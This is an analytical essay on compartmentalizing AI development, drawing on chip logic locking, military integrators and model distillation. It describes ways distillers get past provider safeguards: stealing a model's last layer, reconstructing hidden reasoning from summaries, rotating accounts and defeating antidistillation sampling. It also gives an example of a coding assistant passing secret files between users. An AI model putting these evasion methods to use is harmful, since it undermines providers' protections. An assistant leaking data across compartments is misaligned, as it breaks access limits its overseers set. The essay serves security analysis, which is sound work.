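Logic locking lets one factory make the whole chip but adds gates that work properly only with a secret key, which the owner loads after manufacture. The simplest lock is an XOR gate, written ⊕, which passes a signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and flips it if the bit is 1. Suppose a chip should compute a AND b, and the designer locks both inputs:

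output = (a ⊕ k₁) AND (b ⊕ k₂)

The correct key is 00. An attacker who has the locked design and has bought a working chip can find it with one test instead of trying all four keys. When a and b are both 1, the locked design outputs 1 with key 00 and 0 with any other key. The working chip outputs 1, which rules out the other three keys.

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, automated this with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver finds an input for which at least two of the remaining keys give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the chip, and the solver discards every key that gives the wrong output. When no such input is left, all the remaining keys make the chip behave correctly. According to *Cute-Lock* (2025), this attack efficiently broke almost all the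 early locking schemes.

Designers responded with locks for which a wrong key causes errors on only a few inputs. Each test then eliminates very few keys, so the number of tests needed grows exponentially with key length. But a chip with a wrong key now works almost all the time, which may be good enough for a pirate. *Evaluating Structural and SAT Attack Resilience in Cryptographic Dynamic Logic Locking* (2026) adds that these locks leave recognizable structures in the circuit that an attacker can look for.

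The SAT attack also works on split chips. Other researchers treated each missing wire as a switch with an unknown setting and searched for settings that matched a working chip's behavior. They recovered a logically equivalent design for every circuit they tried, including the 94,249-component circuit where layout clues had revealed only 17% of the connections. The attacker needs a working chip, which is easy to get if it is a phone processor but much harder if it is in a military satellite.

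### Recent work

*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) combined the two approaches by putting the locks in the lower layers and supplying the key through the trusted upper wiring. The paper proposed this because nearly all earlier protections for split chips lacked formal guarantees and tended to add large overheads.

Locking by itself hasn't become much more secure. Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Logic Encryption* that researchers have found weaknesses in most locking schemes, and that recent attacks mostly don't need a working chip. One machine-learning attack predicted the hidden connections in some advanced locks with up to 100% accuracy. Karn and colleagues propose encrypting the circuit itself. They write its gates as a string of bits, encrypt the string, turn the result into a different circuit, and add a second circuit that corrects the output.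 Their design did better than earlier ones against several of these attacks, but they tested it on old benchmark circuits and did not consider an attacker with a working chip. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) also found that existing attacks broke four well-known types of lock with little computation, while its cipher-based design resisted them.

Splitting has better prospects in chips built from chiplets, which are small separate pieces of silicon mounted on a shared base called an interposer. AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already sell such chips. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) suggests buying chiplets from untrusted suppliers and having a trusted domestic factory make the interposer, which uses 65- or 90-nanometer technology old enough for such a factory to manage. The interposer hides the wiring between chiplets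 and can also check their messages, blocking any chiplet that tries to read memory without permission. On a 64-core design, the checks reduced performance by about 4% on average. That overhead is much lower than k-security's, but the interposer mainly limits what a bad chiplet can do and doesn't hide the chiplet's own design from the factory that makes it.

### What carries over to AI

The proximity attack succeeded because the software had designed all the parts to work well together. AI parts also have to fit together, and their specifications can reveal as much as a chip layout. A supplier that receives an order for a million chemistry problems with checkable answers can guess how the post-training performer will use them. Someone who holds the first half of a jointly trained model's layers knows what kind of numbers the missing half has to accept, and could attach new layers and train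 those. It isn't clear how much computing power this would save, because the researchers deliberately scrambled the boundaries between shards in the Pluralis experiments on repairing a model.

Hiding the connections also reduces performance in both fields. Simply splitting a chip lowers its performance by about 5%, but much of the protection disappears once the attacker starts guessing the hidden connections, and stronger versions need far more wiring. In AI, the loss ranges from the few points FlexOlmo lost by training its experts separately to a slowdown of a thousandfold or more for cryptographic computation.

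An AI program would have a harder time than chip makers because a damaged model is often easier to repair than a miswired chip. A copied chip with 13% of its hidden connections wrong gives almost random answers, and the pirate may not know which wires to fix. More training can often repair a model with missing or damaged parts, because it adjusts the weights without anyone having to locate the errors. Some models, such as Ai2's EMO, don't need all their parts for a given task. An untrusted performer might therefore need only a rough substitute for whatever the program withheld.

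Splitting a chip's manufacture between two factories still requires trusting the one that finishes the chip, because it handles both halves of the design. But that factory can finish only the wafers it receives, so the first factory can limit how many chips it makes. Oak Ridge had this kind of control over production, which an AI integrator's suppliers would lack.

The comparison is weakest when it comes to deciding how to split the design. A chip designer has a complete diagram before sending anything to a factory, so it can choose which wires to hide and calculate k in advance. An AI developer specifies the number of layers and how they connect, but training determines what each part of the model does. The program can't plan to withhold the weights that will be good at finding software flaws, because nobody knows beforehand where they will be. By the time researchers could look for them,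 some performer would probably have the whole model.

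## The integrator who must put the parts together

An integrator has to decide how the performers' parts will connect, and it must have the finished system to test it, as Los Alamos had the bomb. For an AI model, that usually means having all the weights. On large military programs, governments have given the job to several kinds of organization. Those governments mostly worried about whether the integrator was competent and honest, but their experience also shows how much power an integrator has.

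### A Navy office and a firm that couldn't build

The Navy integrated its Polaris missile itself. In late 1955 it set up the Special Projects Office, under Rear Admiral William Raborn, to fit a nuclear missile into a submarine. The office hired Lockheed for the missile, Aerojet for the rocket motors, General Electric for guidance equipment, Westinghouse for the launching tubes and Sperry for navigation. No company had a contract for the whole system. The office's engineers decided how the pieces would fit and settled the contractors' disputes. A submarine fired Polaris from underwater in July 1960 and went on patrol with it that November, about three years earlier than the Navy had planned before Sputnik. The first version had a shorter range than the Navy wanted.

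Polaris also had top priority and plenty of money, so its success doesn't prove that any government office could do as well. Harvey Sapolsky, a political scientist who wrote a history of the program, found that PERT, the charting method that made its managers famous, helped them more in keeping outside officials away than in running the work.

The Air Force didn't think it had enough engineers to do the same for Atlas, its first intercontinental ballistic missile. In 1954 it hired Ramo-Wooldridge, a firm that two former Hughes Aircraft engineers had founded the year before. Ramo-Wooldridge wrote specifications, checked the contractors' designs and analyzed tests, while the Air Force signed the contracts. In return, the Air Force barred the firm from building the missile's hardware. Contractors had to show Ramo-Wooldridge their designs, and would have been much less willing to do so if the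 firm could use those designs to win the next order. Atlas made its first successful flight in December 1957.

The ban became harder to maintain as the firm grew. In 1958 Ramo-Wooldridge merged with Thompson Products, a parts manufacturer that had financed it, and a subsidiary carried on the missile work. Other contractors complained that the subsidiary knew their secrets while its parent sold hardware. After criticism in Congress, the Air Force set up a nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, in 1960 to take over much of the work. The hardware ban had reduced the firm's reasons to favor itself, but it couldn't remove the knowledge the firm had already gained.

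### Boeing and the Army's future

Future Combat Systems (FCS), which began development in 2003, was meant to replace most of the Army's combat equipment with new vehicles, sensors and weapons that shared a network. The Army hired Boeing as lead systems integrator, a contractor that manages a whole program and performs some of the government's usual duties. *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the Army considered its own workforce too compartmentalized for the job. Infantry, armor, artillery and aviation had each developed their own equipment, and the Army had rarely managed to make it work together afterward. The Army was also short of software engineers. On the team developing the network, the integrator's representatives outnumbered the Army's 28 to 1.

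Boeing also built some of the parts. The unit that served as integrator wrote the basic software that every FCS system had to use, and another Boeing unit won the subcontract for the soldiers' displays. Boeing helped refine the requirements and jointly led the organization that tested the prototypes, so GAO asked whether Boeing was too involved in testing its own solution. A new contract in 2006 barred Boeing and its partner, Science Applications International Corporation, from competing for any more subcontracts, but Boeing kept the two software jobs.

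The close partnership also made it hard to assign blame for failures. Army officials helped choose subcontractors as far down as the fourth tier, so they shared responsibility for those firms' performance. The $17.5 billion contract required Boeing only to make its best efforts. By the main design review in 2011, Boeing could have collected over 80% of its fee, although most cost growth in weapons programs comes after that review. The Defense Department replied that the relationship was typical of a major program.

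The Army first intended to use Boeing only for development, so that the company would concentrate on the design instead of future sales. The Army later committed to Boeing for early production as well. Grasso (2010), in *Defense Acquisition*, quotes a GAO official's testimony that the Army thereby gave up "a key point of leverage", its power to choose the manufacturer.

The Pentagon canceled FCS in June 2009. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010), the Army had spent six years and about $18 billion without establishing whether the concept would work. The estimated total cost had risen from $89.8 billion to $159.3 billion, and the planned software had grown from 34 million lines of code to more than 114 million. The integrator arrangement doesn't explain all of this. None of the program's critical technologies was mature when it started, and the Pentagon never held the review it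 had scheduled for 18 months after the start.

### The Coast Guard's advisers

The Coast Guard gave away even more authority in Deepwater, a program to replace or modernize its ships and aircraft. In June 2002 it hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2008) reports that the Coast Guard specified broad abilities, such as intercepting illegal immigrants, and the joint venture decided what equipment would provide them. The Coast Guard had to buy the proposed equipment as a package and couldn't reject individual components.

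The two parent companies were also the main subcontractors. In 2004 GAO reported that they alone decided whether to hold a competition for a ship or aircraft or to supply it themselves. Suppose an outside shipyard offers a boat for $80 million and the integrator's own yard would charge $100 million, including $10 million in profit. Choosing its own yard earns the integrator $10 million and costs the government an extra $20 million. The integrator can also avoid competing on price by writing requirements that only its own boat meets.

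Richard Skinner, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, described the results to Congress. As Skinner (2007), in *Deepwater*, explains, the integrator had full authority over designs, and the Coast Guard's engineers could only advise. The Coast Guard had turned 85% of its 1,175 cutter design standards into guidance, so the bidders could choose alternatives, and the integrator could certify its own compliance. (A Northrop Grumman executive denied to Congress that self-certification had taken place, except in some foreign contracts.)

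In December 2002 the Coast Guard's engineers warned that the largest new cutter had a weak structure. The Coast Guard authorized production anyway in June 2004, and Skinner later found that the hull could not last its intended 30 years in rough seas. The estimated cost of the first two cutters had reached $775 million, not counting repairs to the design and a further $302 million the integrator was claiming.

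The patrol boat project went worse. The Coast Guard planned to lengthen 49 boats from 110 to 123 feet, according to Skinner's *110'/123' Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project, U.S. Coast Guard* (2007). It stopped after eight, and hulls buckled in service. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2009) lists $87 million for the project. The Justice Department sued Bollinger, the shipyard that converted the boats, alleging that it had misrepresented the hulls' strength. Defense Daily reported that Bollinger settled for about $9 million.

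The Coast Guard replaced the contractor as integrator in 2007, which resolved the contractor's conflict of interest. It gained more control over each purchase and could compare the cost of a single ship with its budget, whereas before only a catastrophic overrun would have triggered a warning. But it had trouble filling the jobs this required, and almost 20% were vacant in 2008. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2011) estimated that the program could cost $29.3 billion, about $5 billion above the 2007 baseline, and the network meant to connect the ships and aircraft still didn't work as promised.

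### What Congress prohibited

A 2006 law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, bars a lead integrator on a major Pentagon system from having a direct financial interest in any of its parts. The ban doesn't apply if the secretary of defense certifies that the integrator won the work competitively and that the department guarded against conflicts of interest, or if a subcontractor chose the integrator through a process the integrator didn't control. The Pentagon's purchasing rules still included this limit in May 2026, in DFARS's *209.570-2 Policy*.

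A 2008 law went further, and since October 2010 it has barred the Pentagon from giving a new lead integrator contract for a major system to a company that wasn't already integrating that system when the law passed. The Coast Guard may not use a private lead integrator at all. The U.S. Code's *Title 14—Coast Guard* also requires the service or an independent third party to certify expensive, long-lived equipment, so contractors can't approve their own work.

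These laws would affect an AI program less than they seem to. The 2008 law defines a lead integrator partly as a prime contractor that isn't expected to do a substantial share of the work, so a company that trained most of the model and added other performers' data would probably count as an ordinary prime contractor. The laws also restrict what an integrator can earn from the parts, but a company with no financial interest in them can still copy the assembled model.

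### Parts that fail only together

An ARPA program manager can sometimes avoid appointing a powerful integrator. For the ARPANET, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) published instructions for connecting a computer to its switching machines. Each university could then write its own connecting software without knowing how the switches worked inside, and Lawrence Roberts, the ARPA manager, never had to assemble anything himself.

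Even this network had faults that nobody could find by examining a single part. In 1970 BBN engineers went to Los Angeles and sent traffic in patterns they suspected would cause trouble. The switches filled their memory with fragments of incomplete messages, which left no room for the missing fragments, and the network locked up even though each switch had followed its instructions. BBN corrected the instructions fairly easily because the performers could discuss the problem openly.

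Military hardware also has parts that affect each other. When a new armor for the FCS vehicles proved weaker than expected, the Army let the vehicles grow from 24 tons to as much as 29, which made them too heavy for the transport plane it had planned to use. But an engineer can add up the weights of the armor, engine and gun before anyone builds a vehicle, while no comparable calculation exists for a dataset, a network architecture and a training method.

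When Google trained PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights described in 2022, the loss suddenly jumped on about 20 occasions, which had not happened in smaller versions of the model. Each time, the engineers went back to a copy of the weights saved about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of text. To test whether the text alone was to blame, they trained on the same batches from a different saved copy, and the loss did not jump. The jumps came from particular text reaching the model while its weights were in a particular state.

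Suppose one performer had supplied PaLM's text and another its training code. The first could reread the batches and the second could repeat its tests on small models without either finding a fault. Both could honestly certify their work, and the run would still fail. Finding the cause required running the saved weights, text and code together again, so whoever diagnosed the problem needed access to the complete project.

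That person did not need to take the weights off the cluster, however, because an engineer can roll a training run back 100 steps and skip some text without moving them. A program could therefore let its integrator run experiments and read the measurements but not export the weights. The program would have to check the integrator's code carefully, because code that can read the weights might also be able to send them somewhere.

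### Four possible integrators for AI

An AI program could give the job of integrator to a government laboratory, a company or a multinational body. It could also keep the assembled model inside protected chips and divide control of the decryption key.

| Integrator | Who could copy the weights | Who could block their use | Who would answer for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Its administrators, or officials who can give them orders | The laboratory's leaders and the president, or a board with legal authority | Officials, mostly to a few members of Congress |
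| One company | Its administrators and executives | The company, or the government through contracts and laws | The company, as far as its contract makes it liable |
| Multinational body | Staff at the core facilities, the host country by force, and every member if members receive the file | Whoever controls enough votes, or the host country | The body's leaders, to several governments |
| Shared keys | Enough key holders acting together, or someone who breaks the chips | Enough key holders to prevent approval | Nobody, unless the agreement names someone |

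A government laboratory would most resemble the Navy's Polaris program. But the Navy had enough engineers to supervise its contractors, which the Army and the Coast Guard didn't, and a laboratory would have to compete with AI companies for staff. It would also need a check on its own leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress authorize a board of technical experts to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of their permissions. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing the risks wouldn't assess their own work. The board would give someone outside the management a formal veto, but it couldn't physically prevent an administrator from copying a model.

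A company acting as integrator would have the staff from the first day. It would also have strong reasons to use other performers' ideas in its own products and to write specifications that suited its own tools. The Ramo-Wooldridge solution would be to bar the integrator from selling AI, but that would exclude every company with recent experience of training a frontier model. Grasso also reports a concern that outside firms would find it very hard to replace an integrator that had run a program for years. Replacing one that had kept a copy of the model would be even harder, because the government would also have to make sure that the copy was gone.

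*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is the best-developed multinational proposal. It calls for mid-sized AI powers to share costs, data and researchers, with a few core facilities doing the most concentrated work. It projects that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion by 2028, which several countries could pay for more easily together than one could alone. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly, which is the most important decision for a compartmentalized program. If ten members each receive the weights under a license, each will hold a complete capability. If a central body runs the model instead, the members depend on that body and on its host country, whose police could enter the building.

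Abecassis and colleagues also want to avoid slow decisions by consensus, so a member might not have a veto. They argue that a partnership of countries with different interests would find it harder to withhold the technology from everyone else. That may well be true, but it is a drawback if the aim is to contain the capability.

Shared keys come closest to a program in which no performer has the whole model. If any m of n key holders can approve releasing the key, m of them could conspire to copy the weights, and n − m + 1 could block use of the weights by refusing. Suppose there are five holders, each with an independent 5% chance of turning dishonest in a year and a separate 5% chance of refusing to cooperate when needed.

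| Approvals required | Chance that enough are dishonest | Chance that refusals block use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring all five holders to agree makes a conspiracy extremely unlikely, but lets any one of them stop the program. Requiring three of five looks like a sensible compromise if the holders are independent. The figures don't cover a physical attack on the chips or an error in software that all five approved. Such an error would also lead to a dispute over blame, since each holder could say it had relied on the others to check the code. A program could name one organization to answer for failures, but that organization would need enough control to prevent them, and would then start to resemble an ordinary integrator.

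### One guarded copy

Supporters of a single integrator can reply that one well-guarded copy is easier to protect than many. If ten companies held complete models, each with a 5% risk of theft a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 40% a year, the same as for ten distributed training sites. A single integrator would be safer even if spies were seven times as likely to succeed against it as against any one company.

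Simple rules can also reduce the risk from insiders. Suppose 30 employees could each export the weights alone, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of doing so for a spy. The chance of a theft in a given year is then about 14%. If every export needs two of them, that chance falls to about 1%, even assuming that two dishonest employees always find each other.

A single integrator may still hold several copies of the model. If it runs the model in ten data centers, a thief has ten places to try, and the program keeps its advantage only if the integrator guards them better than ten separate companies would. The two-person rule is also weaker against a director who can order both employees to approve an export.

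The larger problem is that guards protect the integrator's copy from everyone except the integrator. Taking the model away from nine of ten companies makes it harder for outsiders to steal. But it also removes the rivals that could expose wrongdoing, as Forethought warned, and leaves the tenth company more powerful than any of the ten was before.

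## Capability that leaks through a model's outputs

A program could keep its data, methods and weights in separate compartments and still leak much of the finished model's ability through the model's answers. A rival with an ordinary account can collect those answers and train its own model to write similar ones, a practice known as distillation, without learning how the original model works or who built which part. Compartments inside the program can't prevent this, because the answers come from the complete model.

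### Teachers and students

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the one that learns from it the student. The student's developer writes a large set of questions, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. Training then works much as it does in pretraining. The student reads a question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and the training code makes the teacher's next token more probable. For an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

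L_text = −Σ_t log S_t(y_t)

where S_t(y_t) is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token at step t.

The teacher also computes a probability for every token it could have written instead. A developer who can see all of these, written Q_t(v) for each possible token v, can use a more informative loss:

L_full = −Σ_t Σ_v Q_t(v) · log S_t(v)

Suppose the teacher is continuing a restaurant review that begins "The soup was", and it assigns 60% to "cold", 30% to "salty" and 10% to "superb". If the teacher writes "cold", the student learns from the text only that "cold" is a good choice. From the full probabilities, it also learns that "salty" is half as likely and "superb" a sixth as likely. The student could eventually learn the same thing from text alone, since a thousand reviews would contain the three words in about those proportions, but its developer would have to pay for all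 of them.

Frontier labs routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, using the full probabilities the large model assigns to each possible next token. Outsiders usually get only the text, but they can train on that too. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne.

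### What students learn well and badly

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on the same math questions with distillation and with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the training code makes successful attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning produced higher accuracy than distillation in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than either alone.

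Distillation let a student solve a wider range of problems, though unreliably. Reinforcement learning then made the student more reliable. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. A batch of 16 attempts will almost never include a success, so reinforcement learning will almost always have no success to reinforce. If the teacher's examples raise the success rate to 5%, 56% of batches will include at least one.

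A distiller still needs a decent model to start from and plenty of its own computing power, since reinforcement learning is the most compute-intensive part of post-training. Reuters reports that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

When a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers, reasoning skill seems to carry over to subjects that those answers barely mention. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports, from the company's own research, that distilling a frontier model can help a student gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contain little about either. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards, although it can pick up other traits that nobody would notice in the text. If Anthropic is right, a program that refused every question about weapons could still help a rival build a model that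 was good at designing them.

### Why developers hide the reasoning

A worked solution to 17 × 23 (17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 3 is 51, and the sum is 391) shows a method for multiplying other numbers, while the answer alone is useful only for that one question. Reasoning models write out long solutions, including false starts and checks, before they answer. A pretrained model that learns from these solutions already knows most of the individual steps and mainly has to learn when to use them, so a fairly small number of examples can teach it a lot.

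Most developers of closed models now show users only the final answer and a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic also has a smaller model paraphrase many of the notes its Fable 5 model writes between tool calls. To test these defenses, the company fine-tuned base models on real transcripts. The defenses clearly reduced the models' gains in coding and cybersecurity, but the results for biology were mixed, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's assessment. Anthropic described the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

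Summaries may protect less than Anthropic's test suggests. Javaheri and colleagues gave a weak model a teacher model's summaries and final answers and had it write plausible full reasoning. Student models trained on these reconstructions at first did worse than students trained on the teacher's real reasoning, but the gap almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. They got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. They criticize earlier tests, including Anthropic's, for measuring the student before any reinforcement learning, because a serious competitor would keep training.

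The student models in these tests had at most 3 billion weights and worked only on math, so the results don't establish how much a frontier-scale student would gain. The basic problem probably still applies to larger models, because a mathematician who asks for a proof needs all the steps, and someone distilling the model wants those same steps.

### A layer recovered in 2024

Distillation copies behavior, but for a while customers could also recover some of a commercial model's weights. A language model's last layer turns a list of numbers, often a few thousand, into a score for each token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Because there are fewer numbers than scores, the scores can't all vary independently. In a toy model with two internal numbers and three tokens, the third score might always equal the sum of the first two. Anyone who saw enough scores could notice this pattern, conclude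 that the model had two internal numbers, and learn something about the weights that produced it.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did the same with matrix algebra. The companies reported probabilities for only the top few tokens, but they also let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens, which was enough to work out the remaining scores. For under $20, the researchers recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, except for a change of coordinates that no outsider could determine. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the layer's width and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost under $2,000.

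Carlini and colleagues were still far from having a working copy. In LLaMA 7B, an open model, the last layer contains about 131 million weights, under 2% of the total. The researchers told the providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Kolter, 2025) notes that the threat of distillation gives providers another reason to hide token probabilities.

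### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the labs went through resellers. Anthropic traced the campaigns partly through network addresses and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

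By September Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs and reporting much larger numbers for some of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

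According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from companies that resold access to Claude and recorded their customers' conversations. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own users' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training.

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory the same month against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies claim that these companies, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, extracted billions of tokens from American models and made distillation the core of their development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the data.

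*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) highlights the advisory's lists of the models each company targeted. At least one list contains a mistake. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but neither American model was available until later in 2025. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so the agencies may have only the dates wrong.

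Chinese regulators discussed the issue with US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. But defending the technique doesn't address Anthropic's allegation that the resellers used fake identities and stolen payment cards, which would be fraud whatever the buyers did with the answers.

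The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped. The US official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Either heavy distillation or a shortage of chips would produce a lag like this, since a company that learns from a competitor's answers has to wait for the competitor's model.

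The size of the campaigns fits both accounts. At 1,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 150 billion tokens, less than 1% of a 20-trillion-token pretraining run. Claude's answers therefore could not have replaced pretraining but could have supplied a large part of post-training, which uses much less text. Most of the evidence for the accusations comes from the US government and the American companies, which compete with the accused labs, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind it.

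Reuters did find independent evidence of the practice in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government records, which showed that distillation of American models had spread from universities into industry. Government documents encouraged distillation but did not tell companies to use American models. In an earlier review of more than 80 papers and patents, described in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), Reuters found that military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems.

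### What the defenses cost

Providers can verify customers' identities and close suspicious accounts, but a determined distiller can get more accounts. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. A seller of transcripts can avoid both measures, because the accounts it records may belong to honest customers.

Usage limits have a similar weakness. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. With a limit of 100 a day per account, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to keep up that volume. That is plausible, since a single reseller network had already run more than 20,000 at once. The limit would also interfere with honest programmers whose AI tools send hundreds of requests a day.

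Looking for suspicious patterns across many accounts is more promising, because a single prompt rarely identifies a distiller. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that people use the same kinds of prompts for harmless purposes. However, searching for patterns can still produce many false alarms. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of distillers while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 distillers and about 1,000 honest customers.

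False alarms matter even more if the provider secretly changes its answers, as the three US agencies recommend for suspected distillers. In the example above, about eleven of every twelve people who received altered answers would be honest customers, and they wouldn't know their answers had been changed. The agencies also warn that the Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore treats altering answers as a contest in which the changes must both harm the student model and escape notice.

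Antidistillation sampling, the best-known way to make such changes, alters the teacher's choice of words. At each step, the provider uses a stand-in student to estimate how much each possible token would harm a model trained on it. The provider then multiplies the token's probability by e^(λd), where d is the estimated harm and λ sets the strength of the defense, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the teacher would choose one phrase 60% of the time and another 40%, and only the second would harm a student trained on it, with λd equal to 1. The teacher will now choose the second phrase 64% of the time, and ideally a reader will find it as good as the first.

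In practice readers do notice. Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of this defense, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. Even the smallest loss would probably be too much for a commercial product. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two milder versions did almost as well as a student trained on unaltered answers. Only the strongest version did lasting damage to the student, mainly because the teacher had become so bad. The drop in accuracy also understates the harm to users. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher could still reach the right answer while its reasoning deteriorated, for example by switching to another language partway through answering a question in English. The defense also takes extra computing power, because the stand-in student has to run alongside the teacher.

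Refusing a whole category of questions worked better in at least one case. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees considered weaker. One company's refusals therefore do little good if a comparable model answers the same questions, and they also turn away security workers with legitimate needs.

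A provider can also limit who gets access to the model. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill its Mythos models, which aren't open to the general public. Fable 5, which is open to the public, came out in June 2026, and by September the US agencies were accusing Moonshot of using it to train Kimi K3. Anthropic could have missed attempts to distill Mythos, but a distiller is much easier to spot among a small number of known customers.

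### Keeping the model inside

A program could go further and let no outsider query its model. This would prevent outsiders from distilling it, but the program would lose income from customers, the chance to learn of flaws that outside users find, and most of the good the model could do. Some models may be worth keeping internal anyway. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions one that Anthropic uses internally and has no plans to release.

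The people inside could still copy the answers. The 133 million exchanges in that headline were between contractors and Anthropic's models over eleven months, and there were nearly as many as in Alibaba's whole campaign. Nothing suggests that anyone used them for distillation, but the volume shows how much output people who work for a lab can receive. In a program with many performers, if 500 employees at one company each asked the model 200 questions per working day, the company would collect about 25 million answers a year, more than all three labs in Anthropic's February report combined.

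Answers are also easier to take away than weights. At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges come to roughly 64 gigabytes of text, while a trillion-weight model fills two terabytes. Taking answers is also harder to detect, because they have to reach the people who asked for them and a folder of solved engineering problems looks like normal work. A large outgoing file of weights should raise an alarm, since weights don't normally need to leave a server.

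A program has some advantages over a company that sells to the public. It knows who its users are, can keep every answer on its own computers, and can set a quota for each performer based on its task. It could also restrict questions by need to know, so that a performer working on batteries could ask about chemistry but not software flaws. This would limit what each performer collected directly, though reasoning skill could still carry over from one subject to another. Evaluators would be the hardest to restrict, because they have to test everything the model can do and keep the answers as evidence.

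## AI models as workers inside the compartments

Need-to-know rules are meant for people, but models now write most of the code at the leading AI labs and do part of the research. A model doing a researcher's job has to read what the researcher would have read. The same model can do thousands of these jobs at once, in every compartment, so it may have access to more of a program than any employee does.

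### An assistant with everyone's files

Suppose Dr. Chen's company gives all its researchers one coding assistant and lets it search the whole codebase so that it makes better suggestions. Chen, who is cleared only for the SUMMIT data work, starts a script for a training run, and the assistant fills in settings it found in the ALPINE team's files. Chen didn't ask for secret information and may not realize that she has received it.

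An AI assistant with broader permissions than any individual user becomes a channel between users, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include among the ways to lose an insight. ALPINE's access list doesn't prevent this, because the assistant is on it.

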